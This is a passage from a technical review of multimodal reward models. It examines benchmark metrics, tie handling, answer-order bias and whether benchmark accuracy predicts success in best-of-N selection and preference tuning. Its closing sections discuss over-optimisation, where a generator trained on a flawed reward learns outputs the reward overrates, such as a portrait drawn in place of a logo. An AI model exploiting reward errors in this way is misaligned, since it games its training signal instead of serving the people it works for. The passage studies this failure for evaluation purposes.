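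The larger model hadn't lost an understanding of social bias. In repeated short training runs, the correlation between the scores a model gave and answer length was −0.57 for the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The models averaged 96.7% and 56.9% in these runs, so the smaller model's lead wasn't due to chance, but the larger model's score clearly depends on details of training.

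The bias category, with 508 pairs, reverses the overall ranking. The smaller model leads on the full public benchmark, 70.8% to 65.9%, but the larger model leads by about 71.6% to 67.3% when those pairs are excluded.

The comparison of scorers excludes this category, which makes sense for measuring what they learned about images. But the result still matters for deployment, because a scorer that gets 18.7% on these pairs rates the biased answer higher most of the time, whatever the reason.

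### Two scorers with nearly the same accuracy

Two reward models can have nearly equal accuracy and still have learned different things. The two scorers in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that tied on a benchmark but differed on hallucination are a good example, because their training differed in only one respect. Both used the same frozen 2-billion-parameter model and 15,000 altered captions from the same collection. The researchers ranked the captions by how much each alteration lowered CLIP's score for the match between caption and image. One scorer learned from the quarter with the largest drops, and the other from the quarter with the smallest.

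| Test | One scorer | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| Hallucination in VL-RewardBench | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Reasoning in VL-RewardBench | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The first row leaves out social bias and visual question answering. On the remaining 3,003 pairs, the scorers differ by about 18 correct verdicts, which is well within sampling error. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 6.4-point difference on hallucination. The difference on reasoning is about the same size but could be chance, because that category has fewer than half as many pairs. Each scorer comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to the run rather than the captions.

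Averaging hallucination and reasoning accuracy equally gives 67.7% for one scorer and 67.6% for the other, so a macro average can hide the difference between them on VL-RewardBench as well.

A second comparison, on a 4-billion-parameter model, gives less striking results. The scorer trained on alterations that CLIP detects easily was 4.4 points better on hallucination and 1.6 points better on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. Choosing the scorer with the higher benchmark score would also have selected the one that was better on hallucination.

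### Several answers to the same prompt

Pairwise accuracy scores every pair separately, but best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning compare several outputs for one prompt. MM-RLHF-RewardBench has a stricter measure, Acc+, which is the share of prompts where the model ranks every pair correctly. If the true order of three answers is A, B, C and the model ranks them B, A, C, it gets two of the three pairs right but receives no credit for that prompt under Acc+.

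The two measures can rank models differently. In Chen and colleagues' results, UnifiedReward-Think has higher pairwise accuracy than Skywork-VL Reward, 78.8% against 70.6%, but lower Acc+, 54.4% against 58.7%. With 46 prompts, these percentages imply that Skywork-VL Reward makes more mistakes but on slightly fewer prompts, with 50 wrong pairs across 19 prompts against UnifiedReward-Think's 36 across 21.

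The reversal amounts to two prompts, so it is weak evidence that Skywork-VL Reward is better at ranking complete sets. The concentration of its errors is more informative, because they seem to come from certain questions it can't judge at all. If the errors had been spread randomly and every prompt had the same number of pairs, its Acc+ would have been about 28%, less than half the actual figure.

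Acc+ penalises every error equally, whether it involves the best two answers or the worst two. In best-of-N selection, only the choice of the top answer matters. Top-one accuracy, the share of prompts for which the reward model gives its highest score to the answer people liked best, would measure that more directly.

Top-one accuracy can be much lower than pairwise accuracy. Hu and colleagues had judges choose among eight outputs by knockout tournament, so the best output had to win three comparisons in a row. If a judge picks the better output in 75% of comparisons and its errors are independent, the best output wins the tournament only 42% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice.

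A judge that compares outputs two at a time can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The winner then depends on the order in which the outputs are compared. A reward model that gives each output its own score can't make this error, since numbers always have a consistent order.

### Ties

Yasunaga et al. and Hu et al. removed pairs that most annotators considered equal. This makes the labels clearer, but the benchmarks then can't test whether a model scores equally good outputs equally. Reinforcement learning rewards higher-scoring outputs more, so a reward model that scores equally good outputs differently will train the generator to favour something irrelevant.

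Very different judges can have the same accuracy when ties are included in the figure. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are ties. One judge never declares a tie and picks the winner in 60 of the other 80 pairs. Another recognises 15 of the ties, picks the winner in 45 of the other pairs, and wrongly declares a tie in 20. Both score 60%, but the first recognises 0% of the ties and the second 75%. Researchers should therefore report the share of ties recognised separately from accuracy on pairs with a winner.

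For a model that outputs scores, researchers should use separate pairs to choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Jin and colleagues chose this threshold on the test itself, which inflates the model's accuracy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives half a point when two scores are exactly equal, but this rule hardly ever matters because exact equality is rare.

Dropping ties also changes which skills a dataset covers. When Chen and colleagues had AI judges compare answers by criterion, the judges declared a tie in 44.7% of comparisons on recognising celebrities but only 0.7% of those on geometry. Chen and colleagues kept such ties in training and used the squared score difference as the loss, which pushes the two scores together.

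### Answer order and stated criteria

Hu and colleagues show each pair to a judge in both orders and count the two verdicts separately. A judge that always picks the first output gets exactly 50%. If c is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders and s is the share where its choice changes with the order, then

accuracy = c + s/2

Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3% accuracy could therefore mean that it picks the right output in both orders on anywhere from 53% to 76% of pairs, assuming it never declares a tie. Answer-order consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same output in both orders, would narrow this range. It has to be read alongside accuracy because a consistent judge can still pick the wrong output in both orders.

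Scores on VL-RewardBench are based on the majority of five verdicts, so a developer who asks the judge only once may get lower accuracy. GPT-4o's macro accuracy was 60.3% with one verdict and 62.7% with seven.

When a model scores each output separately, the order of the outputs doesn't affect which one it prefers. Zhang and colleagues' format for comparing generated images gives the model both images together, so their order can affect the result. Shuffling the images in training should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it.

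Most benchmarks also assume that each pair has one correct winner, whatever the user cares about. When Jin and colleagues built Omni-RewardBench, they noted that there was no common framework for testing specific written criteria across different kinds of multimodal task. A paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics uses the same name for a different benchmark, so results from the two shouldn't be ranked together.

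A stricter test of whether a reward model follows stated criteria would use each pair of outputs twice, with criteria that favour opposite outputs, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that ignores the criteria would pick the same output both times. Its pairwise accuracy would be 50%, which could be mistaken for modest skill on a hard benchmark, but it would score zero on the stricter test. Removing the image from a test is a similar check, of whether the verdict depends on the image as it should.

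### The case for a single figure

A developer usually has to choose one reward model, and a single accuracy figure allows that choice even when no model leads on all of a dozen separate measures. The single figure also has less sampling error than the category scores it combines. The error is about 2.5 points for VL-RewardBench as a whole, compared with almost 7 for its general questions. Many apparent strengths and weaknesses in small categories will disappear when someone repeats the test.

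Reporting many measures also makes it easier to advertise a favourable one. Among the trained reward models in Chen and colleagues' VL-RewardBench comparison, a different model leads each of the three categories, so three teams could each claim first place. Choosing a single figure in advance prevents this. Li, Wei and colleagues found that judges with higher overall scores tended to be better at selecting answers, which is some evidence that such a figure is also useful.

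These are good reasons to have a single figure, but they don't justify using the same one for every purpose. A developer can weight each category by how often it will come up:

weighted accuracy = Σ (share of expected use × accuracy in that category)

Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward have nearly equal reasoning scores, so which one has the higher overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the balance between general and hallucination questions. IXC-2.5-Reward scores higher if general questions make up more than about half of those two categories combined, and Skywork-VL Reward scores higher otherwise. Macro accuracy weights the two categories equally, so the models nearly tie on it.

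A model can still have the highest weighted average while failing badly in a rare but important category. To avoid choosing such a model, the developer can first rule out any model below a minimum accuracy, such as 60% on safety, and then choose the one with the highest weighted average among the rest. The minimum should apply only to categories with enough pairs to measure accuracy.

Research on transfer needs a separate score for each task type, because an average combines gains on some types with losses on others. The most useful addition to these papers would be a file listing the model's choice for every pair of answers. Other researchers could then calculate any average they need, compare two models on the same pairs, and check for a preference for long answers without rerunning the models.

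## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

Developers compare reward models by benchmark accuracy, but they use them to pick outputs or to train other models. Two benchmark papers report that judges with higher scores also pick better outputs. In later experiments, several trained reward models did well on a benchmark but picked outputs no better than chance, or worse.

### Judges that score higher and select better

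Li, Wei and colleagues had judges do best-of-N selection on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images. The judges' scores on VL-RewardBench had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy of the answers they picked.

This result covers one task. With 16 judges, as in the paper's main comparison, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from about 0.73 to 0.97. With only six, the range would start at about 0.33.

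The judges are general-purpose vision-language models working from a prompt, and their overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranges from 28.2% to 67.2%. A correlation across such a wide range mostly shows that the best commercial models are better judges than small open ones, which few developers would doubt. It is less useful for choosing between two reward models a few points apart. If the relationship is linear with equal scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.46 among judges whose scores vary a quarter as much.

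The benchmark and the task also share a source. About a quarter of VL-RewardBench consists of reasoning pairs, whose questions come from MMMU-Pro and MathVerse. A judge that can answer MMMU-Pro questions has an advantage on both, so the same correlation with an unrelated task would be stronger evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness.

Hu and colleagues report a similar result for Multimodal RewardBench 2. In the abstract, they write that scores correlate strongly with success on downstream tasks under best-of-N selection. They give no coefficient, number of judges or list of tasks there, so it is hard to know how much weight the result deserves. The judges' scores again range widely, from 59% for GPT-4o to 75–80% for Gemini 3 Pro.

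### Choosing among 64 answers

Li, Wen and colleagues ran a similar test with reward models they had trained. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three open-ended benchmarks: MM-Vet (several visual skills), LLaVA-Bench (helpfulness) and MMHal-V (faithfulness to the image). Each reward model picked one answer per question, and GPT-4o graded the picks.

The table's accuracy columns describe the ordinary reward models. The last three columns show the ordinary model's result first, then the result after shortcut-aware training, which gives more weight to pairs that need the image.

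| Training data | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on the other two | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | n/a | n/a | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 79.3 | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 100.0 | 53.9 | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 71.3 | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

A reward model can be accurate on its own test set and still lead to worse answers when used to choose among them. The ordinary RLHF-V model is right on 87.0% of its own test pairs, but using it to choose among 64 answers lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9. The POVID model has a perfect score on its own test set, but using it in the same way lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6.

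Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets is a much better guide to usefulness than accuracy on a model's own data. Comparing the three ordinary models in pairs on three tests gives nine comparisons. The model with higher accuracy on unfamiliar datasets picked better answers in eight of them. The model with higher accuracy on its own data did so in four, and three of those depend on a lead of 0.1 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three models and the unfamiliar datasets differ for each.

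Shortcut-aware training gives better evidence for the same conclusion. It slightly lowered average accuracy on the dataset a model was trained on but raised it by about 10 points on unfamiliar datasets. All nine selection scores rose along with accuracy on the unfamiliar data, although some of the gains are tiny, such as 0.04 on MMHal-V, and Li, Wen and colleagues give no error margins.

The baseline may exaggerate the harm, because a generator's normal answer is often better than a random sample from it. Sampling adds variety but lowers quality somewhat. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, an 8-billion-parameter generator answered 48.1% of one set of counting and spatial questions correctly when it always took the most probable next word, and 43.6% when one of its 16 samples was chosen at random. If InternVL2-8B behaves similarly, part of the RLHF-V model's 3.5-point loss comes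 from sampling, but the results don't include the random-choice row needed to measure how much.

### The same scorers with different candidates

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* includes that row for its scoring heads. For each prompt, the heads choose among 16 candidates from a generator with 2 or 8 billion parameters. One task is a set of 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photographs. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

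| Method of selection | VL-RewardBench score | 2B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | n/a | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | n/a | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood, no training | 56.9 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B scorer | 66.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B scorer | 68.2 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect choice | n/a | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The log-likelihood method picks the answer to which the untrained 2B model assigns the highest probability. It scores 10 points below the 2B scorer on VL-RewardBench but is almost as good at choosing among the 8B generator's answers, and the difference there could be due to chance.

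The 8B scorer leads the 2B scorer by 65.8% to 60.2% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but there is no sign that its higher benchmark scores made it more useful. On the same questions, it does better than the 2B scorer with the 2B generator's answers but worse with the 8B generator's. The differences are 10 and 18 questions out of 500, from one run each, so this reversal may not repeat.

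Whether any scorer was worth using depended more on the generator. On the hard questions, about 85% of the 8B generator's candidates typically agreed on an answer, and that answer was wrong about a third of the time. Majority vote can't correct an error that most of the candidates share, so the outside scorers beat it by 7 to 11 points. On MathVista and MMMU, where agreement was a better sign of a correct answer, majority vote beat the scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

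This also limits what Li, Wei and colleagues' correlation can establish. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and better judges may well pick better answers to such questions than worse judges do while all of them are still less accurate than a simple vote.

A good scorer should be more valuable for captioning than for tasks where a majority vote can settle the answer. The researchers measured hallucination with CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with those labelled in the photograph, and counted the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object. Across four combinations of prompts and generators, that share averaged 37% for the generators' normal captions, 39% for captions chosen at random and almost 40% for those chosen by the 8B scorer. Perfect selection would have brought it below 8%. The same scorer is 76.5% accurate on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench.

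A further test helps explain the difference. When the researchers added altered copies of captions to the candidates, every scorer ranked an original above its own copy at least 93% of the time. Training on pairs had prepared the scorers to detect when changing one fact made a caption worse, but they could not identify the most truthful of 16 separately written captions. Those captions also differ in length, order and choice of detail, and these differences can easily affect the score more than one wrong object does.

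One of the two scorers that nearly tied in the previous comparison did better than the 8B scorer on captions, with 3.8 points less hallucination, but 2.9 points worse on questions.

### Retraining on the generator's own outputs

The researchers then built new training pairs from the generators' own candidates. They labelled the candidates automatically, using exact answers for questions and CHAIR for captions, and paired a correct output with an incorrect one for the same prompt. This gave 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from questions.

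The retrained 2B scorer was the best of the three at picking captions, cutting caption hallucination by 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1) compared with the generators' normal captions. But it was the least accurate on VL-RewardBench, scoring 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the 2B and 8B scorers trained on altered captions.

CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the test result, so the scorer may just have learned what CHAIR rewards. CHAIR recognises only the objects in the COCO dataset. A caption can score better by mentioning fewer of these objects, and a false colour or an invented action doesn't count against it. The captions mention fewer absent objects, which is useful, but they may not be more accurate overall or as informative as before. The researchers say a separate measure would be needed to settle this.

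The training pairs also seem to come from the same candidate pools as the test. A version trained without one of the two caption sets still cut hallucination on that set by 4.1 points, which is the fairer figure. But even this version was trained on CHAIR labels for other COCO photographs.

A scorer may be able to select better without losing benchmark accuracy. The paper's abstract says the retrained scorer did worse on every reward benchmark, but it scored 53.9% on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 53.3% for the scorer it replaced. Further training on the generators' outputs also raised a 4-billion-parameter scorer's VL-RewardBench accuracy from 68.0% to 69.0%. Both changes are within sampling error. The paper gives no caption results for the 4-billion-parameter scorer, so it is unclear whether it improved on both captions and benchmarks.

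The failure was clearer on generated images. The image generator Qwen-Image made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether each picture had the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Pictures chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. Those chosen by the 2B scorer trained only on captions passed 6.5 percentage points less often (95% interval 1.6 to 11.6), even though this scorer does slightly better than GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench.

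VL-RewardBench contains no generated images, so that failure is mainly evidence against using a benchmark for a task type it doesn't cover. An 8B scorer trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by the detector was 5.4 points better than random. The same detector again supplied the labels and graded the result, though on new prompts. Of the 2B and 8B scorers trained this way, the one that did better on image selection did worse on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which does include generated images.

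### Training generators with UnifiedReward

Wang and colleagues tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO on preference pairs chosen by UnifiedReward, and compared the result with the same model tuned on pairs chosen by LLaVA-Critic. Both sets of pairs used the same source of questions.

| Test | Before tuning | With LLaVA-Critic | With UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
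| WildVision | 54.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench-Wilder | 67.8 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| MMHal | 3.19 | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| MathVista | 62.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| TextVQA | 80.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

UnifiedReward scores 66.1% on VL-RewardBench and LLaVA-Critic scores 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark correctly predicts which model does better on the four open-ended tests in the first rows, but it poorly predicts by how much. LLaVA-Critic produced about 90% of UnifiedReward's gain on LLaVA-Bench and 96% on WildVision. The benchmark's filter for hard pairs probably explains much of this mismatch.

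The gains are also concentrated in open-ended tests, which language models usually grade. Scores on MathVista and TextVQA, which have fixed answers, hardly changed. For video, tuning LLaVA-Video-7B with UnifiedReward raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on three tests graded by GPT-3.5, but by only 0.2 to 1.4 points on three multiple-choice tests. The training data had no multiple-choice questions, which may explain the difference, but the tuned models may also have learned a style that graders score highly.

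The usefulness of a reward model for training image generators is mostly measured with other reward models. DPO with UnifiedReward raised SDXL-Turbo's PickScore from 43.24 to 63.32, HPSv2 from 29.37 to 32.44 and ImageReward from 0.82 to 1.05. All three scores come from models that, like UnifiedReward, learned from people's choices between generated images. If those people tended to choose vivid, polished pictures whatever the prompt, all of these models could share that bias, and a generator could raise every score by producing such pictures.

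GPT-4o and UnifiedReward are almost equally accurate on generated images in Jin and colleagues' benchmark. But when Wang and colleagues used each model to choose training pairs for SDXL, GPT-4o's pairs raised PickScore by 1.3 points and UnifiedReward's raised it by 10.5. UnifiedReward may be much more useful for training than its accuracy suggests, or its preferences may simply be closer to PickScore's.

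VBench, a more independent measure for video generation, combines automatic tests of quality and agreement with the prompt. T2V-Turbo's total rose from 80.95 to 82.10, compared with 81.80 after training on VideoDPO's own pairs. Most of the rise to 82.10 came from quality, while the prompt-agreement score rose only from 73.93 to 74.06.

Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of the tuned generators. A useful test would have people compare pictures from the original and tuned versions on new prompts, without knowing which version made which, and judge how well each picture matches the prompt separately from how good it looks. Detecting a 55% preference for the tuned version would take about 780 independent comparisons, and a 60% preference about 200. Both are far fewer than the 236,000 examples used to train UnifiedReward.

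A random control is also important because preference training can help even when the reward model contributes little. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, one round of DPO cut the share of captions with hallucinations from 44.6% to 39.0% when the 8B scorer chose the pairs. Choosing pairs at random cut it to 41.2%, more than half that reduction. The scorer's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances for error.

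Wang and colleagues ran this control on SDXL. Random pairs raised PickScore by only 0.5 points and lowered the other two scores, so UnifiedReward's choices clearly affected the result. It is still unknown whether people would prefer the result.

### Why stronger optimisation makes errors worse

A reward model's score can be written as

score = quality + error

Picking the highest-scoring output favours both good outputs and those that the reward model overrates. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 75%. On average, the higher-scoring of 2 outputs then has quality 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and its score overstates that quality by 0.4. With 16 outputs, both figures are about 1.2, and with 64 they are about 1.7.

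In this example, picking from more outputs always helps, even though the scores become more misleading. Selection does harm when low-quality outputs get the most inflated scores. This happens if a reward model gives higher scores for extra detail and the most detailed answers contain the most mistakes. A larger pool is more likely to include such an answer. Pairwise accuracy on a benchmark can't rule this out, because detail and mistakes may be related differently in the generator's outputs.

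Reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's errors more than best-of-N selection does. Best-of-N selection only chooses among outputs the generator already produces, but training changes the generator, so outputs that the reward model overrates can go from rare to common. Scores then keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Direct evidence with multimodal reward models is limited. Li, Wen and colleagues report that their shortcut-aware models resisted over-optimisation better than ordinary ones as the number of candidates grew towards 64. Wang and colleagues' results from tuning FLUX.1-dev with GRPO may show over-optimisation.

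| Reward used for tuning | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.40 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 33.35 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| PickScore | 33.61 | 1.32 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 34.43 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

Tuning on HPSv2 or PickScore raised ImageReward and the aesthetic score but lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The images may have become more attractive but less faithful to the prompts. Tuning on UnifiedReward raised the CLIP score by 0.03, a negligible gain. CLIP is a crude measure, and the table shows only the end of training. A more convincing test would collect human ratings at several points during training and check whether they fall while the reward keeps rising.

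The clearest 2026 example of over-optimisation is still one from Su and colleagues, in which a generator trained on HPSv3's scores drew a portrait instead of a logo. This one case does not show how common over-optimisation is.

### What each result covers

The positive and negative findings come from quite different tests.

| Source | Judges | Task | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wei and colleagues | prompted general-purpose models | MMMU-Pro questions | several answers per question |
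| Li, Wen and colleagues | reward models trained on three datasets, from one base model | open-ended questions about images | 64 answers from InternVL2-8B |
| *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* | small scoring heads on frozen models | captions, questions and generated images | 16 texts from Qwen3-VL, or 12 images from Qwen-Image |

The findings are compatible. When judges differ greatly in general ability, the more able ones will tend to do better on most benchmarks and at most kinds of selection. Reward models built on the same or similar base models differ mainly in what they learned from their training pairs, which may make them better at judging one generator's outputs but worse at judging another's. For these models, a benchmark score predicts usefulness only to the extent that the benchmark's pairs resemble the choices the model will have to make.

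A very low benchmark score can still be a useful warning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a scorer that learned to prefer human captions to the generator's own. The scorer got 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, and in all four caption tests it picked captions with more hallucination than random choice did.

The paper recommends choosing among the remaining reward models by testing how well each one picks the best output from the developer's own generator. The test should include random choice, majority vote and log-likelihood, since each takes little compute and sometimes does as well as a trained scorer. With 500 prompts and accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Developers should repeat the test when the generator changes, because the best scorer may change too.
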